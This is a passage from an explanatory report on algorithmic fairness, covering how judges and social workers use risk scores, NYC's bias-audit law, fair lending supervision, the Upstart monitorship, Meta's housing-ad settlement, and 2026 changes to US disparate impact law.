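Online experiments have found biased use of scores even when no real case is at stake. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a score. Participants could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they responded to the score differently depending on race. In a related experiment that year, *Disparate Interactions*, seeing a score raised participants' estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The participants were not judges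 and saw only short profiles, so they had little useful knowledge to add to the score.

Some judges do add useful knowledge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that about 90 per cent of the bail judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness, which an average across all judges would have hidden.

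### Why the results differ

The child protection agencies and the courts differ in several ways at once:

| Setting | What people know beyond the score | Who decides | What it takes to depart from the tool | Racial gap after the tool arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado hotline | The new allegation and details of the family's history | A team of about five, unanimously | Nothing, as the tool makes no recommendation | Probably narrower for low-scoring children |
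| Allegheny hotline | The new allegation and details of the family's history | A screener, with a supervisor's review | A supervisor's approval, for high scores | Probably slightly narrower |
| Kentucky bail | The charge and details of the case | One judge | The judge's own decision | Wider |
| Virginia sentencing | The full case after conviction | One judge | The judge's own decision | Less clear, as the main departures concerned age |

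The best-tested of the possible explanations is that a recommendation itself influences decisions, apart from the information in the score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, first circulated in 2023 and reissued in 2026, compares Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not, and finds that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient. Allegheny's results also suggest this, because the lasting change came where the tool set a default. But a default narrows a gap between groups only if people depart from it about equally often for each group, which Kentucky's judges did not do.

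There is also some evidence that information beyond the score may help people decide when to depart from it. A technical fault in Allegheny once gave screeners wrong scores for some children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score in those cases, which suggests that they were checking it against other information. It also found no evidence that screeners added to past injustice by following the tool more readily for one racial group than another. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, however, so the fault was a mild test. In the courts, Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges relied more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic details. No study has randomly varied how much decision-makers know beyond the score.

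Most evidence on teams comes from laboratory experiments. Grimon and Mills cite an experiment by Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) in which groups using AI advice to predict reoffending made fairer decisions than individuals. This supports the idea that Colorado's discussions helped, but the participants were not professionals deciding real cases.

Incentives may matter a great deal. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is public, whereas nobody finds out that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation protects judges from this blame. If judges expect more blame for releasing Black defendants, that could also explain their overrides, but this is speculation. Social workers also fear missing a dangerous case, so fear of blame alone cannot explain why the settings differ. The Joint Research Centre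 paid all the professionals in its experiment by results, so the experiment can't show the effect of a different incentive.

Allegheny's supervisors must approve some departures and Colorado's workers must convince their colleagues, while a judge can usually act alone. These checks may explain the agencies' narrower gaps, but that has not been tested, and the two agencies also have different laws, staff and goals from the courts. The Colorado workers told Grimon and Mills that they wanted greater equality, and a workforce with that aim might have used the score well under any rules. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, notes that most studies of how such tools affect official decisions cover a single jurisdiction or rely on hypothetical cases, so it is largely uncertain whether their results apply elsewhere.

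## Mandatory and public bias audits

Teams and supervisors can correct a risk score only from inside the organisation that uses it. A *bias audit*, which checks a system for differences between groups, can bring in an outsider. Suppose an auditor finds that an employer's screening tool recommends women at 0.70 times the rate for men. This finding helps women only if someone who can change or drop the tool learns of it and has a reason to act, such as fear of a lawsuit or bad publicity. An audit therefore achieves nothing if it misses the disparity, if the result stays hidden, or if the people who see it cannot or will not act.

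### Gender Shades and public naming

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned people, so they assembled a set of photographs of members of parliament with a better balance of sex and skin colour. In May 2017 they tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on these photographs. All three made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

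The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

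| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

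All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced theirs, so naming them probably sped up the repairs. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos adds less evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start.

Conditions were also unusually favourable because the disparity was very large, the press reported it, and each company owned its model and faced named competitors.

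The follow-up measured the software, not how customers used it. Police forces mostly want to match a face to an identity, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. When these checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Even perfect accuracy would not determine whom the police search for or what they do after a match. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon halted or limited sales to the police in June 2020, but this followed nationwide protests over racism, so the audit was at most part of the reason.

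### What New York City requires

Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own targets and published without anyone's permission. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, instead makes employers commission and publish audits of some of their hiring and promotion tools. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The employer must then do three things:

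- **Audit.** An independent auditor calculates impact ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
- **Publish.** The employer posts a summary of the latest results on its website.
- **Notify.** The employer tells candidates in the city that it will use such a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to ask for an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40, keep using the tool and still comply, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

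When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 65 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 35 / 65 = 0.54.

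### Whether the audit finds the disparity

City rules let an auditor combine data from different jobs, and even from different employers that use the same tool. This can hide disparities completely:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio of lower rate to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 20 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 14 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 34 of 200 | 34 of 200 | 1.00 |

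The tool fails the 0.80 threshold for women in job A and for men in job B. The pooled audit shows perfect equality, but women who apply for job A are still at a disadvantage.

Pooling jobs can also show a disparity that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants for job A and a tenth for job B, regardless of sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply for A, and 20 men and 80 women for B, the tool selects 42 men and 18 women in all. The pooled ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.43, though the rates are equal within each job.

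Pooling has hidden adverse impact in practice. In the pymetrics records, the pooled ratio for Black applicants showed no adverse impact, although about one position in ten did. Pymetrics' own researchers had missed this in an earlier analysis because they pooled all the applications. Bommasani and colleagues found the same pattern for Asian applicants, with adverse impact in 5.3 per cent of positions. The affected positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black candidates and 15 per cent of those from Asian candidates. Even pooling positions by occupational group, such as management or sales, hid almost all the disparities. If the models had recommended all applicants to the affected positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

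Bommasani and colleagues did not examine any audit filed under Local Law 144, but they point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all of a vendor's data, so tools like these could pass. They want auditors to measure each position separately. This is the right default, but it brings back the problem of small numbers. In their own analysis, they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants in a group had reported their race. An auditor could reasonably publish both separate and pooled figures, and pool only similar jobs.

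The study is also limited as evidence of discrimination because it does not establish whom the employers hired, how well the scores predicted performance, or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. The summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* goes further than the paper in saying that the tools discriminated, since a low ratio is only the first step in a legal case.

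Even an audit of every position would miss some harms. Of applicants who sought ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4 per cent were recommended for none, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An impact ratio cannot detect this, because the people rejected everywhere might come equally from every group, and no single employer can see their results elsewhere.

Missing demographic data also make the reported ratios uncertain. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published under the law by November 2024, and 83 per cent of these lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but the auditor left out 50 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 / 150 = 0.30 and the ratio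 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Under such extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.80. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the missing applicants are assumed to be spread across groups like the known ones.

The law allows an employer with too few real records to use "test data", and about one audit report in six relied on it. In a few of these, the auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those audits contained hardly any information about the tool, because random scores will almost always make the groups look equal, however the tool treats real applicants.

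### Whether anyone learns of it

Even a good audit has to be available to people outside the firm. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a jobseeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

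The students found no audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but these employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some might not use such a tool, or might give its score slightly less weight than an interview, in which case the law does not apply. Others might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted a report that the students didn't find. Some might have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, because it depends on how much weight recruiters give a score.

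A missing audit therefore does not show whether an employer broke the law. Published audits are a poor guide to unpublished ones, because employers have a strong motive to withhold bad results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.60 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If 50 of 100 audited tools passed, and employers published 20 of the passes and 2 of the failures, 91 per cent of the published audits would be favourable even though only half the tools had passed.

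The published results are less uniformly good than they first seemed. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.80, but Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one. These figures may be compatible because Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If ratios fall below 0.80 at random at the rate they found, about half of reports with 30 ratios will include at least one. Gerchick and colleagues' count is more useful because it covers more audits, but it still excludes whatever employers chose not to post.

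Gerchick and colleagues found different employers posting what appeared to be the same analysis of the same vendor's tools, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Some employers also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier record. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the ones they studied, which a jobseeker will not do.

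### Whether anyone has a reason to act

Enforcement of the law relies mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled them between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

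The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the posting of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison is strong evidence that the department's checks were superficial. It provides no evidence about the much larger number of employers that had published nothing, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit.

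The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that it declined to study why so few people complain, set up ways to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because applicants rejected by a tool will rarely know that the employer used one, and better complaint handling will not help much if hardly anyone complains.

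New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. Illinois has acted more directly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required notice since January 2026.

### When a vendor controls the model

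An employer may not be able to fix a tool that gets an unfavourable audit. Most employers lease these tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings. Barcelona's employment agency was in the same position. IBM could retrain its own face classifier, but a firm that leases a screening tool can usually only change how it uses the scores.

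In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much fairer a college can make a model's output when a vendor controls the model. Many colleges buy "early warning systems" that predict which students will fail to finish their courses, so that advisers can offer help. The vendor chooses the data, the definition of success and what the model optimises. The college sees a score for each student and can move the cut-off, or adjust the scores using its own records. Using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, the researchers built such a model, treated it as if a vendor owned it, and tried six published methods of making its output fairer.

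The methods shifted disparities without consistently reducing them. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when adjustments bring a college's dashboard metrics closer together while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

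For example, suppose an adviser has time for 40 students, and the system lists 30 domestic and 10 international students. To even out the numbers, the college replaces 10 of the domestic students with 10 international ones. The list now has 20 of each, but if 5 of the students removed were struggling and only 3 of those added are, two fewer struggling students get help. A better model might find more of the struggling students in both groups, but only the vendor can build it.

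The study simulated a vendor's restrictions at a single college and measured predictions, not whether students stayed enrolled. The same concern probably applies to hiring, where employers have even less freedom because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

Employers can calculate impact ratios for each job from their own records, without access to the model. They can also lower the cut-off for everyone, which usually brings the impact ratio closer to 1 but gives recruiters more applications to read, or stop using the tool for jobs where it performs badly. Employers have the most influence before they sign a contract, when they can insist on results for each position, notice of updates and permission for outside tests. Large customers are more likely to get these terms than small ones.

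### Effects on hiring

No study has yet linked mandatory bias audits to a change in who gets hired. Wright and colleagues concluded that Local Law 144, as the city implemented it, provides no way to know whether discrimination has fallen. Tracking the published ratios would not show this either. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 with a 2024 successor, and some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. The average ratio could also rise because employers with poor results had stopped publishing.

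A better study would compare applicants for similar jobs inside and outside New York City, before and after the law took effect in July 2023. It would need records from a vendor or a group of large employers, including those that never posted an audit. The pymetrics data would have been a good starting point, but they end in December 2022.

Such a study would also have to follow employers that stop using their tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This choice removes any bias in the tool from those decisions, but it helps applicants only if the company's recruiters are fairer than the tool. No law requires the company to publish impact ratios for its recruiters' decisions.

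## Supervision by regulators and enforcement of discrimination law

Federal employment law, like New York City's audit law, relies mainly on complaints. A worker who suspects discrimination files a charge with the EEOC, which investigates and either sues the employer or tells the worker they may sue. US lending law adds *supervision*, in which examiners inspect a lender's models, test results and decisions even if no one has complained. Examiners can tell the lender to correct the problems they find, and can start formal enforcement if it doesn't. They also see the results of thousands of applicants, whereas a person refused a loan usually sees only their own.

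### Inside the lenders' fairness programmes

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders check their models. The law has prohibited lenders from discriminating for about 50 years, so their programmes are probably the longest-running attempt to make algorithms fair. Every interviewee who worked at an institution covered by fair lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team.

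The team usually starts by sorting models by how directly they affect customers, and those that approve or price loans get the most thorough check. Staff then review the variables, looking for race and sex and for proxies, which are variables so closely correlated with race or sex that they can stand in for them. Some lenders keep a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear connection to credit.

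For the riskiest models, the team also tests for disparate impact, often with the impact ratio. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't record applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Beyond that, practice varies widely because regulators never prescribed a method. One lender compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and treated a match as a sign of low risk. If 10 per cent of Black borrowers and 6 per cent of white borrowers had defaulted, a model that predicted the same rates would pass, no matter how few Black applicants it approved. A lawyer at another lender said the company often didn't test ordinary credit models because it saw little value in testing them.

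### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a disparity is expected to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described a simple method called drop-one, in which staff remove one variable, retrain the model, check whether the disparity shrinks, and repeat with the next variable. This can miss better models, because when two variables carry nearly the same information, removing only one of them changes little. A few lenders instead built thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

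Suppose a search of this kind leaves a lender with two models for the same 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,680 (58.5%) |
| Black applicants approved | 960 (48%) | 1,080 (54%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Expected defaults | 288 | 294 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted. Both models approve 5,760 people, but model B approves 120 more Black applicants and 120 fewer white ones than model A, and leads to six more defaults. If the lender loses $8,000 on each default, the six extra defaults cost $48,000, or about $8 per loan. A lender can choose B if it tolerates a 1 per cent loss of accuracy, but not if it tolerates none. The lender should test B on new data before switching, because the model that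 looks fairest among thousands of candidates may do so partly by chance.

Many of the lenders in the study would accept very little loss of performance in exchange for a fairer model. One interviewee said that modellers would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. Another thought this was inconsistent, because lenders might let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent as it aged before they retrained it. The fair lending team could only advise, and executives could reject a fairer model as too expensive.

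Many lenders also withhold data on race and the results of fairness tests from the people who build their models, because they fear that using such data would itself count as discrimination. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

### What examinations seem to achieve

Interviewees said that lenders did this work more because of examinations than because of the risk of lawsuits. One lawyer said the firm worried more about regulators because "we go through fair lending exams all the time". The same lawyer's team documented its searches for alternatives because examiners expected to see them. Many lenders tested only for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also covers other characteristics, such as age and national origin.

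The interviews are good evidence of what lenders do, but they do not show how far gaps in lending fell. Some firms mainly wanted a search that would look credible to an examiner, and a search helps applicants only if it leads to a different model. The interviewees had reasons to present their work favourably, and none came from a small lender or a state regulator. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily connect an examiner's demands with later approval rates.

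### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an online lending platform, let outsiders test its model and publish what they found. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart's use of education data might penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm reported its results in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

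Upstart changed how it used education data before the tests began. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also set apart colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one racial minority and compared them with one another. If a college's graduates earned 10 per cent more than the average for this group, Upstart treated the college as 10 per cent above the overall average.

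The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants, but no evidence that any single variable in Upstart's model acted as a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Upstart called such gaps an "industry-wide challenge" and attributed them to decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor also identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete.

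Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations. It agreed to test for disparate impact before every model update, and to search for an alternative whenever a group's approval ratio was significantly below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.80. But it planned to use its newest search technique only for ratios below 0.80, citing the cost, and the monitor did not check how well that technique worked.

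Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Models A and B illustrate the dispute, although Upstart's own measure concerned the cash flow from loans. Suppose A's AUC ranges from 0.770 to 0.790 depending on which borrowers are in the test. The monitor would accept B because its AUC of 0.776 is within that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. If both score the same borrowers, an unusual sample affects them in much the same way, so a difference of 0.004 can be real even though A's range is much wider.

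Upstart's method is better for finding out whether B is less accurate, but a real difference may still be too small to matter. No statistical test can determine how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller disparity. Relman Colfax warned that if alternatives must perform exactly as well as the existing model, lenders may rarely adopt one, because developers built the existing model to perform as well as possible.

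The monitorship therefore changed Upstart's procedures, but its findings on approval rates came from an earlier version of the model, so they can't show whether more Black applicants later got loans.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department has produced better evidence on outcomes. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms delivered housing advertisements unequally by sex and race, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Meta paid the maximum civil penalty, $115,054, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. It admitted no liability, but agreed to build what it called a Variance Reduction System.

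The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. Suppose women receive 50 per cent of all advertising shown to an advertiser's target audience, but 60 per cent of the showings of one housing advertisement. Women are 10 percentage points above their expected share and men 10 points below. The variance is half the sum of these differences, or 10 points. The system then raises the advertiser's automatic bids for users when it predicts that showing them the advertisement will reduce the variance, and can lower the bids for others. It estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

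The settlement set targets for the share of advertisements that had to stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these results for housing advertisements shown more than 1,000 times between May and August 2024:

| Variance | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5 points or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10 points or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
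| Race, 5 points or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy, was the settlement's official reviewer. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the totals that Guidehouse used to recalculate the results. These results show that Meta met the targets, but not how much the system changed. Meta's engineers measured the change in a two-week randomised test, described in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The better of two versions cut the share of advertisements with a variance above 10 points by 76 per cent for sex and 54 per cent for race.

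Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. They used advertisements for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was always above 10 points without the system and always below 10 with it. The researchers had to estimate the expected shares from the advertisements that used the system, which may have made those advertisements look closer to target than they were. But advertisements that had leaned towards different races moved towards the same mix, so the system clearly had an effect.

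Whether Meta's system helped anyone is disputed. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. The settlement also measures variance by how many times an advertisement is shown rather than how many people see it. If men and women had equal expected shares, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that split the advertiser's budget and found that it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so the lost reach and higher cost were avoidable.

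A smaller part of their study suggests that the legal targets mattered. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its showings went to Black users. With a job or credit label the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without any label. Meta used the same basic technology for all three categories, but the variance fell below 10 points only where a court could enforce a target. The researchers tested only one advertisement on three audiences, and Meta may have had other reasons for treating the categories differently. None of this research measures who went on to rent or buy a home.

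### The law at the end of 2026

US federal agencies are now withdrawing from much of this work. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large lenders, issued a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The change took effect on 21 July. The bureau had already said in a memo that it would not conduct bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. *The Fair Lending Model* describes conditions before the rule and warns that supervision which depends on regulators' discretion can change quickly when the government does.

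The rule does not settle what the 1974 Act means. *The Fair Lending Model* notes that courts have consistently read the Act as prohibiting disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the separate Fair Housing Act. A borrower may therefore still be able to sue over a disparity that the bureau's examiners no longer look for, which makes lending law more like employment law.

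The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to groups that have had less access to it. Upstart had proposed such a programme to reduce its disparities.

In employment, a 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines in June 2026. Neither can repeal the rules for disparate impact claims that Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue, but with less help from the government.

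American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules for lenders. Colorado, by contrast, dropped its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes this duty and instead requires disclosures and documentation for automated tools used in important decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026).

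Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado's law voids contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover another's liability for that other party's own discriminatory acts. A vendor that leases a tool to an employer could then no longer make the employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

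The EU's AI Act comes closer to supervision because it will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, manage risks and keep technical records that authorities can inspect. The authority that already supervises a bank will normally oversee its credit-scoring systems too. But the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU must rely mainly on older equality laws, which prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

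### Arguments over disparate impact

Supporters of disparate impact liability argue that harmful barriers often involve no provable intent. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, gives an example that did not involve AI. A trucking company rejected women, many of whom had already worked successfully as drivers, because of a test that it could not show was related to the job. The EEOC won the women relief under disparate impact law. The argument is stronger for a model trained on thousands of variables, since it has no intent to prove and its developers may not know why it rejects someone. Burrows adds that the law gives employers a reason to check that a tool measures the skills a job requires, which also helps them hire well.

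Opponents object partly on legal grounds. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB argues that the 1974 Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race, and that these words do not refer to an action's effects. The other main objection is that companies will favour some groups to keep their ratios above a threshold, and so treat individuals differently because of race. Burrows replies that the law protects every group and forbids only disparities that an employer cannot justify.

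The lending interviews offer some evidence against that second objection, that liability pushes firms to equalise their numbers however much accuracy they lose. Many lenders refused to give up any accuracy for a better ratio and wrote a justification for the disparity instead. They also kept race data away from developers because they feared accusations of unequal treatment. The objection could still hold elsewhere, since an employer without a team to write such justifications might find it cheaper to adjust its numbers. In lending, the more common problem seems to have been that lenders could satisfy the law without changing much.

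### Using the changes as natural experiments

Researchers could use the retreat from disparate impact to estimate how much the old rules achieved, by comparing approval gaps before and after July 2026 in states with and without strict lending rules of their own. Suppose the gap between white and Black applicants was 10 points in both sets of states, then rose to 12 points in states without such rules and 11 in the others. The federal change would appear to have added one point, provided the gaps would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of states.

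Three things could make the effect look smaller than it is. Lenders knew about the executive order more than a year before the rule took effect, so some may have relaxed their checks early. A national lender may also use one model everywhere, in which case California's rules would protect applicants in Texas too. The best public data, which include applicants' race, cover mortgages, where the Fair Housing Act still applies. The effect may therefore be largest for credit cards and personal loans, but to study those, researchers would have to estimate race and persuade lenders to share their records.

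Colorado's original duty to prevent discrimination never took effect, so a study there could test only whether disclosure changes outcomes. It would need approval or hiring records from before January 2027.

Meta's settlement may provide the cheapest test of whether a remedy lasts after court oversight ends. That oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. Imana and colleagues used methods available to any advertiser and published their data, so someone could buy the same pairs of advertisements again. If those labelled as housing now reach nearly the same audience as those labelled as jobs or credit, that would suggest the system worked only while a court could enforce it.

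## Changing the rules and goals that surround an algorithm

Meta's settlement set limits on a disparity and left the company to redesign its software. An institution can also change what a model predicts, what a score entitles someone to, or what decision-makers see. Researchers have examined a change in what a US health-care algorithm predicts and a change in what patients' scores entitle them to in the queue for kidney transplants. Airbnb changed what its hosts could see.

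### Predicting illness instead of cost

US hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

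Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same four chronic illnesses, but care will cost $7,000 for the Black patient and $9,000 for the white patient. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the white patient gets a nurse. Both predictions may be exactly right, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal a problem.

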